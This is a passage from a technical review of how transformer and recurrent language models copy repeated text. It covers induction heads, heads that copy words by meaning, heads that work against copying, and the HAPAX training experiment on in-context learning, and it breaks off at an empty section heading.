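The difference in training data also complicates the comparison between transformers and LSTMs. GPT-2 and the LSTM differ strikingly, but they trained on very different amounts of text. Comparing the LSTM with the Wikitext transformer is fairer, and in that comparison the evidence for ordered recall is a gap of a few percentage points. The study didn't include an LSTM trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, so the results can't show how much of the LSTM's weakness is due to its design.

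Nearly all the evidence comes from one story, with small variations in its wording, and from lists of nouns rather than sentences. Lists are easier to copy in one respect, because no noun appears twice and so each is followed by only one word. In a sentence, a word such as "the" may be followed by different words in different places, and the model must use more of the preceding text to choose between them. However, grammar and meaning also help the model predict a sentence, which they don't do for a list of arbitrary nouns.

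### Order in newer recurrent models

More recent recurrent models retain some order. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested four transformers and three models that rely wholly or partly on a recurrent state: Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma. They inserted the same word several times into a sequence of random tokens and ended the input with that word. All seven models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed the word earlier. This test differs from the noun lists, but a model that kept only an unordered gist would not show this preference.

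A harder version of the test used five three-token "episodes", with 200 random tokens between episodes. The middle token was always the same, so the model had to use the first token to find the right continuation. RecurrentGemma did this about as consistently as the transformers, while Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable. RecurrentGemma also uses attention over recent tokens, so its success doesn't show what recurrence can do alone. The Mamba models are better evidence, and they suggest that a fixed-size state can preserve some order, though less reliably than a transformer does. The 2022 contrast, in which transformers kept the order and recurrent models kept only the gist, is therefore too simple.

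Transformers differ in how they respond to repetition. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 common words in random order and then repeated one word from the middle. Several models, including Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, clearly favored the word that had followed it in the list. The base version of Mistral instead favored the repeated word itself, and Llama 3.1 only slightly favored the following word.

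Llama 3.1 may still have been able to retrieve the list. One repeated word is weak evidence that a whole list is about to repeat. When the same researchers showed models ten examples of 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 learned to copy a new list, but Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn the task. A model's score on such tests depends on both what it can retrieve and whether the input makes copying look appropriate.

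### Verbatim and gist memory in the same model

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that a single transformer can have one group of attention heads that copies individual tokens and another that copies the meaning of whole words. They disabled each group in Llama 2 and other models, then gave the models lists of words to reproduce, translate or replace with synonyms.

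Llama 2 could no longer copy nonsense tokens when its token-copying heads were disabled, but it could still translate. Disabling the meaning-copying heads instead made it worse at translation and synonyms, though it could still copy nonsense tokens. Disabling either group left its ability to copy lists of English words largely intact.

When the researchers disabled 32 token-copying heads and asked the model to copy a sentence exactly, it often paraphrased instead. In one case it kept the general sense but left out "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times".

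When a noun list is repeated, low surprisal on the second "sparrow" shows that the model recovered the right word, but it could have done so by copying the tokens or by retrieving the meaning and converting it back into a word. Only material without meaning, such as nonsense tokens, clearly requires copying token by token.

### Exact copying in the models of 2026

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, cite the noun-list results as evidence that language models have near-perfect short-term memory, at least after enough training. Tests of the newest commercial models support this claim for simple material, although most of these tests use written copies because surprisals are seldom available. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave nine models lists of digits to recall in order. All nine,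 including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were perfect up to 20 digits, whereas people averaged 6.88. The models were also nearly perfect at recalling digits in reverse, which requires more than finding what came next.

Text that repeats itself is much harder to copy. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly but often failed on a long run of a single letter. Given 300 copies of the same letter, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes too few, and sometimes nothing.

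In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in strings made of two symbols. They also built strings of length 1,000 by repeating a short block and then randomly changing some symbols. The more of the blocks they left unchanged, the less often the models copied the whole string correctly.

Both papers explain these failures by how models find their place in the text they are copying. If a model searches for an earlier match to the last few tokens, it does well when there is only one. In a random string of letters, a run of ten almost never occurs twice. With two symbols there are only 1,024 possible runs of ten, so in a random string of 1,000 symbols a given run will occur about once more by chance. In a row of identical letters, every position looks the same, so the model has to keep count of how many it has already copied.

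The 2022 noun lists could not reveal this weakness because no noun occurred twice. They show that GPT-2 retained which noun followed which, which is enough to reproduce such a list in order without encoding that "vapor" was the third word.

Knowing where a passage occurred is a separate ability from recovering its words. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, gave two Llama 3.1 models the full text of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, followed by two 50-word passages from it. Asked which came first, the models were at least 70% accurate when the passages were far apart but close to chance when they were near each other, even though both passages were word for word in the context. Shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences made no significant difference, so the models were not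 mainly working out the order from the plot.

Models also make errors when copying ordinary prose. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) measured how often models reproduced passages from contracts without a mistake. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded 56% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 42% and GPT-4.1 nano 33%. A model can get scores like these even with very low surprisal on each token, because one error makes the whole passage count as a failure. If a model has a 99.8% chance of copying each token correctly, it will reproduce a 300-token passage perfectly only about 55% of the time.

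## Which parts of a transformer do the copying?

Most of the word-for-word copying that researchers have traced in transformers comes from pairs of attention heads. A head in an early layer labels each position with the token before it, and an induction head in a later layer uses those labels to find what followed the current token when it last appeared. Models also contain heads that copy whole words at once and a few that work against copying.

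### The induction circuit step by step

Take the walrus sentence again, without punctuation, and pretend that each word is a single token. The model has just reached the second "repainted":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Walruses | repainted | most | of | Belgium | Walruses | repainted |

Every position has its own vector of numbers, which each layer reads from and adds to. At the start, the vector at position 3 encodes little more than the token "most". The circuit then does the following:

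1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity into the current vector. The vector at position 3 now also records that "repainted" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "repainted", and compares it with a key for every position so far. The keys come from the labels that the previous-token head wrote. Position 3 has the label "repainted", so it matches.
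3. The induction head attends to position 3 and reads the token there, "most".
4. The head's output raises the logit of "most" as the next token. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each token before converting the scores into probabilities.

The circuit needs two layers because a single head calculates the attention between two positions only from their contents. Unless an earlier head has written the label, nothing at position 3 connects "most" with "repainted". Olsson and colleagues tested this by building transformers in which each position's key could include part of the previous position's key, which supplies the label without an earlier head. One-layer models learned to make much better use of their context with this change, but not without it.

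A one-layer transformer can still contain simpler copying heads, which raise the probability of a token they attend to, regardless of what came before it. Such heads could explain why the one-layer model of Armeni, Honey and Linzen benefited slightly from a repeated noun list but did equally well when the nouns were in a different order. Their three-layer model had enough layers for induction but was also insensitive to order, so a model with enough layers doesn't necessarily form the induction circuit.

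Researchers call the version above K-composition, because the earlier head changes the induction head's keys. In the alternative, Q-composition, the earlier head changes the query. A duplicate-token head at position 7 finds the previous "repainted" and copies its position, 2. The induction head then attends to position 3. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this mechanism in GPT-2.

### The attention stripe

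On a grid that shows how much each position attends to every earlier one, an induction head processing repeated text produces a diagonal stripe. Suppose a span of k tokens occurs twice without a gap. The token at position i in the second copy also occurred at position i − k, and the token that followed it then is at i − k + 1. The head therefore attends back by:

i − (i − k + 1) = k − 1

In the walrus example k is 5, and the head at position 7 attends to position 3, four positions back. If g tokens of text separate the sentence from its repetition, the stripe moves to k + g − 1 positions back.

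*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* found that head 5.1 of GPT-2 Small (layer 5, head 1, both counted from zero) had the strongest stripe. During the first copy of a random sequence, when there was nothing to match, this head attended mostly to the token that marks the start of the input.

A stripe at one span length doesn't prove that a head is matching tokens. If the span has 100 tokens, a head that always attends 99 positions back would produce the same stripe. Testing spans of different lengths distinguishes such a head from an induction head, because only the induction head's stripe moves with the length of the span.

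### Definition and scores

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior, because the internal mechanisms of large models are hard to interpret. A head counts as an induction head if it does both prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Prefix matching means attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token or of the last few tokens. Copying means raising the logit of the token the head attends to.

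They measure each property with a separate score, averaged over ten examples:

- **Prefix matching:** They generate 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeat the sequence four times. The score is the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier copies.
- **Copying:** They calculate how a head's output would change the logits if it went straight to the model's final step. Counting only increases, they find the share that goes to the attended token and rescale it to run from −1 to 1.

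Scores for prefix matching and copying form a continuum, so any cutoff for what counts as an induction head is partly a matter of choice. A head can also score high on one measure and low on the other. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copied repeated text scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying, while another scored 0.85 and 0.20. The second head also helped with translation between English, French and German, by attending to the earlier word whose translation was due next. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process this head's output further, which the copying score would miss because it counts only direct effects.

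### When the current word has occurred in several places

Suppose the input contains "My uncle sold my boat to my dentist" twice, and the model has reached "to my" in the second presentation. Lowercase "my" has occurred three times before, followed twice by "boat" and once by "dentist". A head that matches only one token and divides its attention equally would put two-thirds of it on "boat", which is wrong. A head that matches two tokens would attend to "dentist", because "to my" has occurred only once before.

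Olsson and colleagues report that the simplest induction heads match a single token, but that many loosely match several. In a replication published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealized patterns and measured how much of each head's contribution survived. Always attending to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, exact one-token matching preserved about 65% and adding two-token matches preserved another 10%, leaving about a quarter that neither rule captures.

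Matching too little text can make predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that after their models formed induction heads, early in training, the models were worse at predicting "Potter" there because they now predicted "Dursley" again. But the models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the passage.

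### Evidence from interventions

Attention patterns are only correlational evidence. They show where a head reads from while the model copies, but the head's output might have little effect on the prediction. Researchers test for a causal role by changing part of the model while it processes an input. In ablation, they remove a head's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zeros or an average. In patching, they replace the head's output with its output on a different input.

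Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to trace connections between heads in GPT-2 Small. In one of the unfinished sentences they gave the model, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the missing last word should be "Mary". At the second "John", two induction heads attended to the word after the first "John". The researchers then used sentences with different names to change what earlier heads contributed to the induction heads' keys. Changing the contributions of heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the largest effects, and these heads also attended most strongly to the previous token in random sequences.

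This is good evidence that previous-token heads supply the labels for induction heads in a trained model, as in K-composition. The same test on the queries showed no significant effect, so Q-composition doesn't seem to matter much here. However, in this task the induction heads helped the model detect that "John" was repeated and locate where it first appeared, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute to copying a sentence.

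Ablation can also make a head seem less important than it normally is. Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that did most to copy "Mary" to the output, but the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

The causal evidence for induction heads is stronger in small models than in large ones. Olsson and colleagues ablated individual heads in models with up to six layers. In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for nearly all the improvement from context. They did not run these ablations on their larger models, where their evidence is mostly correlational.

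### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

The induction circuit copies one token at a time, but many words consist of several tokens. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy a whole word at once. They reasoned that such a head should help the model predict the word's later tokens as well as its first.

One of their examples is "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contained a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by "w". In a corrupted version, other random tokens replaced the whole first half, so there was no "waxwing" to copy. The researchers took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the last random token before the second "w", and patched it into the corrupted prompt. They then measured how much the probability of "ax" rose at the next position. Averaged over a set C of 1,024 names and other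 multi-token phrases, this gives a concept-copying score:

concept-copying score = (1/|C|) Σ [P(c₂ | patched prompt) − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt)]

Here c₂ is the second token of each phrase. The token-copying score replaces the phrase with random tokens and measures how much the probability of the next token rises.

Few heads ranked high on both scores. The concept-copying heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while the token-copying heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When "windowpane" was about to repeat, the token-copying heads attended to its first piece, "window", and the concept-copying heads to its last, "ane". Earlier research suggests that models usually store the meaning of a whole word at its last token.

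Single heads had very small effects. Even the strongest concept-copying head in Llama 2 raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average. The scores are therefore useful mainly for ranking heads, and removing many heads at once gives stronger evidence. As described earlier, Llama 2 without its token-copying heads could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate, while removing the concept-copying heads had roughly the opposite effect.

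The division is less clear in some other models. Removing the concept-copying heads from OLMo 2 also made it worse at copying nonsense, and removing the token-copying heads from Pythia also made it worse at translation. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation for the Pythia result, but they suggest that its two mechanisms may be partly fused because it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models.

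Another experiment supports the claim that concept-copying heads carry meaning. The researchers recorded the outputs of these heads in Llama 2 while it translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They then patched those outputs into a prompt asking for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese, and the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". The patch changed the concept the model expressed but not the output language.

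In their online summary, Feucht and colleagues compare the two mechanisms to copying a sentence by hand, either letter by letter or by recognizing the words and writing them from memory. A model can likewise reproduce a repeated "windowpane" piece by piece or from its meaning, which explains why removing either group of heads left Llama 2's copying of English word lists largely intact.

These lists were an easy test, however, because the prompt already contained the first nine of the ten repeated words and the researchers scored only the first token of the last one. Whole sentences and code give a model more room to change the form while preserving the meaning. For example, without 32 of its token-copying heads, Llama 3 rewrote a short Python loop as a single line that did the same thing.

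### A comparison with human episodic memory

When people recall a list of words in any order, the next word they recall tends to be one that was near the last, and more often one that came after it than before. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* compares induction heads with an influential explanation of this pattern, the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model. At the center of CMR is a context vector that changes gradually with each word:

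tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βuᵢ

Here tᵢ is the context after word i, and uᵢ is the context associated with that word. The parameter β controls how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps the vector's length at 1. CMR links each word to the context in which it appeared. Recalling a word brings back its context, which makes neighboring words easier to recall because their contexts are similar. The model can recall words strictly in order if β is 1 during both study and recall, but sometimes skips words, as people do, if β is 0.7.

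CMR works much like Q-composition because the current word retrieves a context that acts as a position, and that context retrieves the next word. Real induction heads in GPT-2 showed a similar pattern, with attention scores that were highest near the earlier occurrence of the current token and higher after it than before it. Across 12 models, CMR matched the scores of the top induction heads with an average squared error between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters.

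A good fit doesn't show that a head is an induction head, though, because CMR also fitted a head that attended mainly to the repeated token itself. These scores are also taken before the model converts them into attention weights, and the conversion exaggerates the differences between them. A token whose score is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight. A head can therefore have a broad, human-like curve of scores and still attend almost entirely to one token.

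In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, removing the 10% of heads that best fitted CMR reduced most models' use of context on ordinary web text more than removing random heads did. The paper acknowledges that this result suggests the heads matter but can't show that their resemblance to human memory is the reason.

### Serial recall and what happens without induction heads

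A model's predictions resemble human memory less closely. Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 words in random order and then repeated one from the middle. When a model favored the word that had come next in the list, that word's probability rose sharply, with no comparable rise for the other neighboring words. This looks more like serial recall, in which people reproduce a list in order, than like free recall.

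Bajaj and colleagues then removed either the 100 heads with the highest induction scores or 100 random heads from outside the top 300. The table gives the probability that models without instruction tuning assigned to the word that had followed the repeated word.

| Model | All heads intact | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 7.1% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
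| Qwen2.5 | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

Qwen2.5 fits the expected pattern, although its probabilities are very low throughout. Gemma 2 has by far the largest peak, but removing 100 random heads nearly eliminated it too, so that comparison is weak evidence about induction heads in particular. The contrast in Gemma 2 is clearer with 50 heads removed. The probability was 0.28% after removing induction heads and 3.7% after removing random heads.

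The clearest results come from the task in which models saw ten examples of 14-letter lists and their copies. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 followed one letter with the correct next letter 98% of the time. This fell to 28% when the researchers removed 50 induction heads, but only to 90% when they removed 50 random heads. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 scored 0% without the induction heads and 100% without the random ones. When the researchers removed 100 heads, performance collapsed whether the heads were induction heads or random ones, and Qwen2.5 did slightly worse without the random heads. Removing that many heads probably damages too much of the model to show which heads do the copying.

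The way the study ranked heads is also a problem. Its induction score is the average attention a head gives to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, measured on a repeated sequence of 1,000 tokens. The average score over all heads was 0.54 in the base version of Mistral and at least 0.26 in every model. Taken literally, the average Mistral head gave more than half its attention to one position among more than a thousand. This is hard to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues' finding that only a distinct subset of heads behaved this way. The ablations may still have removed the right heads, but the scores need checking.

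### Heads that push against copying

Removing random heads made the next word in the list more likely in most of the models, and nine times as likely in Llama 3.1. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the removed heads had been counteracting the induction heads. Their experiment doesn't identify which ones, but other researchers have found individual heads that oppose copying.

In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. On repeated random tokens, these heads attend to the token that induction would predict but don't promote it. The researchers call them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and leave their purpose an open question.

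Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 Small, 10.7 and 11.10, that attended to the correct name and made it less likely. When they reversed the sign of these heads' output, the attended name was among the top five predictions 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They also measured each head's effect on repeated random tokens and reported early signs that heads make the correct prediction less likely outside the name task too.

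Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the model's surprisal when copying gives the wrong word. Suppose copying gives the right word nine times out of ten. A model that gives the copied word a probability of 99.9% has almost no surprisal when the copy is right and about 10 bits or more when it is wrong, so its average is at least about 1 bit. Lowering the probability to 90% could reduce the average to 0.47 bits, if the remaining 10% went to the right word whenever copying failed. Training would therefore favor heads that reduce copying when a match is unreliable. On an exact repeat, the same heads would make the model less certain than it could be.

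The effect of an opposing head can depend on the rest of the model. After Wang and colleagues removed the three main name-copying heads, head 11.10 opposed the correct name less strongly, and head 10.7 began to support it.

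## When does copying appear in training, and does other in-context learning depend on it?

Transformers usually begin to copy early in training, within the first 5 billion tokens. Other in-context learning now seems to depend on copying less than some researchers proposed, because models trained with no reward for exact copying still learn many tasks from examples in their input. Those researchers had attributed most in-context learning to copying heads because several other abilities improve at around the same time as copying.

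### Noun lists across training

Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak tracked how copying developed during training in eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, at many points in training. Armeni and colleagues gave Mary's story, with its repeated list of three nouns, to 18 checkpoints of each model, from the untrained network to the finished one.

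In every model, surprisal on the repeated nouns began to fall after 1 to 2 billion training tokens, less than 1% of the total. The improvement levelled off at about 4 billion tokens in most models, but not until about 20 billion in the two smallest. Once a model could retrieve the list, it kept the ability for the rest of training.

The researchers call this a sudden transition, but they had only three checkpoints in the relevant period, at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, those are 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens into training. The ability could have appeared in one jump or grown steadily over 2 or 3 billion tokens.

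Small models depended more on evidence that the list was repeating. In the fully trained 70-million-parameter model, surprisal fell by 62% on the first noun and by 95% on the last. The 62% drop is large given that no noun had matched yet. The colon before each list may be part of the reason, because a model that matches it to the earlier colon can copy the noun that came next.

Armeni and colleagues also compared lists of very concrete nouns, such as "whisky" and "eyebrow", with lists of very abstract ones, such as "oneness" and "spirituality". Around the transition, surprisal dropped 7 to 17 percentage points more for concrete nouns. By the end of training, the gap had nearly disappeared in the larger models and was 2 to 6 points in the three smallest. The researchers speculate that concrete nouns appear in a narrower range of contexts, where repetition is more likely, and that models use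 this pattern early in training. Differences in word frequency or in the number of tokens per noun might also explain some of the gap.

### The transition and the case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues had reported a similar transition two years earlier, using a much broader measure. They compared the average loss on the 50th token of a text with the average loss on the 500th:

use of context = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

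A higher value means the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens. In models with at least two layers, the value was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the overall training loss. One-layer models, which can't form the induction circuit, had no bump and never gained much from context.

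Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models. Literal copying couldn't account for that much, so they suggested that these heads also match and complete patterns approximately. In one example, they gave a model with 13 billion parameters lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, compared with about a quarter if it had spread its attention evenly over the lines. The same head also met the definition of an induction head on random tokens.

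This example shows that a copying head can help with a more abstract task, but not how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads. Better evidence came from the altered architecture described in the previous section, which lets each head blend the key at position j with the key before it:

new keyⱼ = a × keyⱼ + (1 − a) × keyⱼ₋₁

The model learns a value of a between 0 and 1 for each head. The change helped one-layer models, and models with two or more layers improved their use of context earlier in training than usual. Making induction easier therefore changed when models learned to use context, although Olsson and colleagues caution that large models may also use other mechanisms.

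### Why two rising curves are weak evidence

Armeni and colleagues also compared the growth of noun retrieval with progress on standard benchmarks. For the 12-billion-parameter model, noun retrieval had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 with scores on four benchmarks: LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and three sets of questions about science and everyday physics. A Spearman correlation of 1 means that both measures rank the checkpoints in the same order.

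A correlation this high is easy to get during training because nearly all of a model's abilities improve, and the choice of checkpoints makes it easier. Of the 27 checkpoints in this comparison, 12 came within the first 2.1 billion tokens and the other 15 after 6 billion. Suppose two abilities are both poor at the first 12 checkpoints and good at the last 15, but are otherwise unrelated, so the ranking of checkpoints within each group is random. Their expected Spearman coefficient would be 0.74. A slow improvement in both abilities over the rest of training could easily raise it to 0.95.

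Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that one ability depends on the other, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. The transition may be when a model learns to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction possible along with many other things. In-context learning would then improve at the same time as copying without depending on it.

Armeni and colleagues argue that retrieval is necessary for some benchmarks but not sufficient. In one of their examples, Robert gets up at 9am and Samuel at 6am, "so he had less time" before school. To say who "he" is, a model must work out that Robert got up later and then retrieve his name from the sentence. Their results support the claim that retrieval is not sufficient, since even models that retrieved nouns almost perfectly failed some of the harder benchmarks. The claim that retrieval is necessary is plausible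 for tasks whose answers appear in the input, but it rests on an analysis of the tasks, and the correlation adds little support.

### Training a model without rewarding copying

A more direct test is to train a model that has little reason to copy and see what else it fails to learn. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, using a training method called HAPAX, named after "hapax legomenon", the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The paper is the final version of the preprint that counted repeated pairs in the Pile, and was published under its new title in 2026.

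HAPAX leaves a token out of the training loss if it completes a pair that has already occurred in the context. If xⱼ is the token at position j, the positions it leaves out are:

M = { j : (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some i < j }

The loss is the average over the set U of remaining positions:

loss = −(1/|U|) Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁), for t in U

The omitted tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. If "Walruses repainted most of Belgium" appears twice, the loss leaves out the last four words of the second copy. It still includes the second "Walruses", unless the same token came before "Walruses" both times.

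The researchers trained a standard model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. HAPAX left out the 31.7% of tokens that complete a repeated pair. To test whether having less to learn from was enough to weaken copying, the researchers trained a third model with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, this third model copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the standard model and 13.3% for HAPAX, so HAPAX's weaker copying was clearly due to which tokens it left out.

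However, HAPAX discourages copying as well as removing the reward for it. It leaves out of the training loss only the tokens that copying an earlier pair would predict correctly, and keeps those that copying would get wrong. Suppose a text has mentioned New York and then "New" appears again. If "York" follows, that token is left out. If "Hampshire" follows for the first time, the token counts, and a model that copied "York" is penalized.

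Measurements of the attention heads are consistent with this interpretation. In the standard model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, but only one did in the HAPAX model. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model, six made the correct copy less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the standard model.

### Random tokens and Wikipedia text

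Şahin and colleagues tested copying by giving the model a 25-token sequence, followed by its first 24 tokens again, and checking whether the model's top prediction was the 25th. On random tokens, the HAPAX model's accuracy at the end of training was 66% below the standard model's. If the standard model was still near 94%, HAPAX was at about 32%, more than twice its accuracy at step 5,000. So its copying improved even though exact repeats of a pair never counted toward its loss.

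Near-repeats may be one reason. For example, HAPAX doesn't treat "National" with a space in front as a repeat of "National" without one. A stricter version, which also left out pairs of tokens with similar internal representations, removed 52.5% of all tokens from the loss. Its accuracy on random sequences was 89% below the standard model's.

Another reason may be that parts of the induction circuit have other uses. Heads that record the previous token can help a model put together a word that the tokenizer has split. The researchers took the output of a layer containing such heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The untrained model's highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The increase is small, but it suggests that weak prefix matching can arise without training on copying.

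On Wikipedia text, by contrast, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated passages rose early in training and then fell. Its peak was about the same as the model's early accuracy when it saw the first 24 tokens of a passage only once, so the early rise came from better prediction of ordinary English. The later fall suggests that the model was learning to avoid repeating text.

Grammar and topic also help a model predict repeated prose, so a rise in its sentence-repetition score could be mistaken for learning to copy. For example, the HAPAX model's accuracy on the second presentation of Wikipedia text rose during training. Comparing it with accuracy on the first presentation prevents this mistake.

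The HAPAX model could still copy some random sequences even as it got worse at repeated Wikipedia passages. A low score on repeated sentences may therefore mean that a model has learned not to expect repetition in ordinary text, even if it has some ability to copy.

### Tasks with and without the answer in the input

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models tasks with five worked examples in the prompt. In an extractive task, the answer is in the input. Each example might list three words and then repeat the first, and the model has to do the same with three new words. In an abstractive task, the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the input, such as "Cairo" for "Egypt" after examples that pair other countries with their capitals.

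The HAPAX model did much worse than the standard model on extractive tasks. The two models differed significantly on 24 of these tasks, and the standard model was better on 23 of them. When the task was to choose the first of three words, the standard model was correct 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%.

Abstractive tasks showed no such decline. The table gives average accuracy on 34 of them. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one may appear in the examples by chance. The researchers therefore ran each task again with examples that never contained the correct answer.

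| Type of task | Standard model | HAPAX model | Standard model, answer kept out | HAPAX model, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and capitalization rules (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Word translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages and questions (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
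| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

HAPAX was better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the models differed significantly with ordinary examples, and on 26 of 28 when the examples did not include the answer.

The second result partly reflects a test that puts models that copy at a disadvantage. In a sentiment task with only two labels, if the right answer is "positive" and can't appear in the examples, all five examples must say "negative". A model that tends to copy labels will then be wrong nearly every time. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples, the standard model's accuracy on sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while HAPAX's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. This shows that the standard model had been relying on labels in the prompt, but not that HAPAX was better at judging sentiment.

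The tasks on word forms and translation give cleaner evidence because the correct answer rarely appeared in the examples, and excluding it hardly changed the scores. Eight of these tasks showed a significant difference between the models, and HAPAX did better on all eight. For example, it turned verbs into the past tense with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for the standard model. Both models also did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were learning from the prompt and not only drawing on stored knowledge.

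The stricter version of HAPAX did worse than the standard model overall, with average accuracies of 10.9% on ordinary prompts and 12.8% on prompts that left out the answer. It still named capitals about as well as the standard model and was slightly better at translation. Its weakness elsewhere might mean that abstractive tasks need some kind of copying, but it also lost more than half of its training signal, which could explain the weakness instead.

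### What this means for the induction-head hypothesis

The HAPAX results make it unlikely that models must go through the usual copying transition before learning abstractive tasks. In two further pairs of training runs, the standard models' use of context peaked at step 1,600, after about 3.4 billion tokens. Both the standard and the HAPAX models stayed below 3% accuracy on abstractive tasks with the answer kept out until step 3,000, or about 6.3 billion tokens. Accuracy then rose in both, though the HAPAX models had never gone through the transition.

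Şahin and colleagues also found that the broad measure used by Olsson and colleagues mainly reflects copying. When they recalculated L₅₀ − L₅₀₀ using only texts in which neither token completed a repeated pair, the standard model's sudden jump disappeared, and the difference between its score and HAPAX's was no longer statistically significant. Olsson and colleagues may therefore have been right that induction heads account for much of in-context learning as they measured it, because repetition does so much to make later tokens easier to predict. But their measure is of little use for assessing the ability to learn a new task from examples, which is different.

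The approximate matching that Olsson and colleagues proposed could still be important. HAPAX targets exact repeats of a pair of tokens, and it left the heads that copy whole words by meaning largely intact. The model also developed heads that identify which task the examples demonstrate, and removing them made it worse at abstractive tasks. Some of these heads might work similarly to induction heads, but match meanings instead of tokens.

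A model can also rely on copying heads for a task that another model learns to do without them. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, cite work by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a small share of the strongest induction heads reduced the benefit of examples on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%. This result is compatible with HAPAX because it concerns the heads that a finished model uses, whereas HAPAX concerns what a model can learn when training discourages copying.

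### What a high induction score can show

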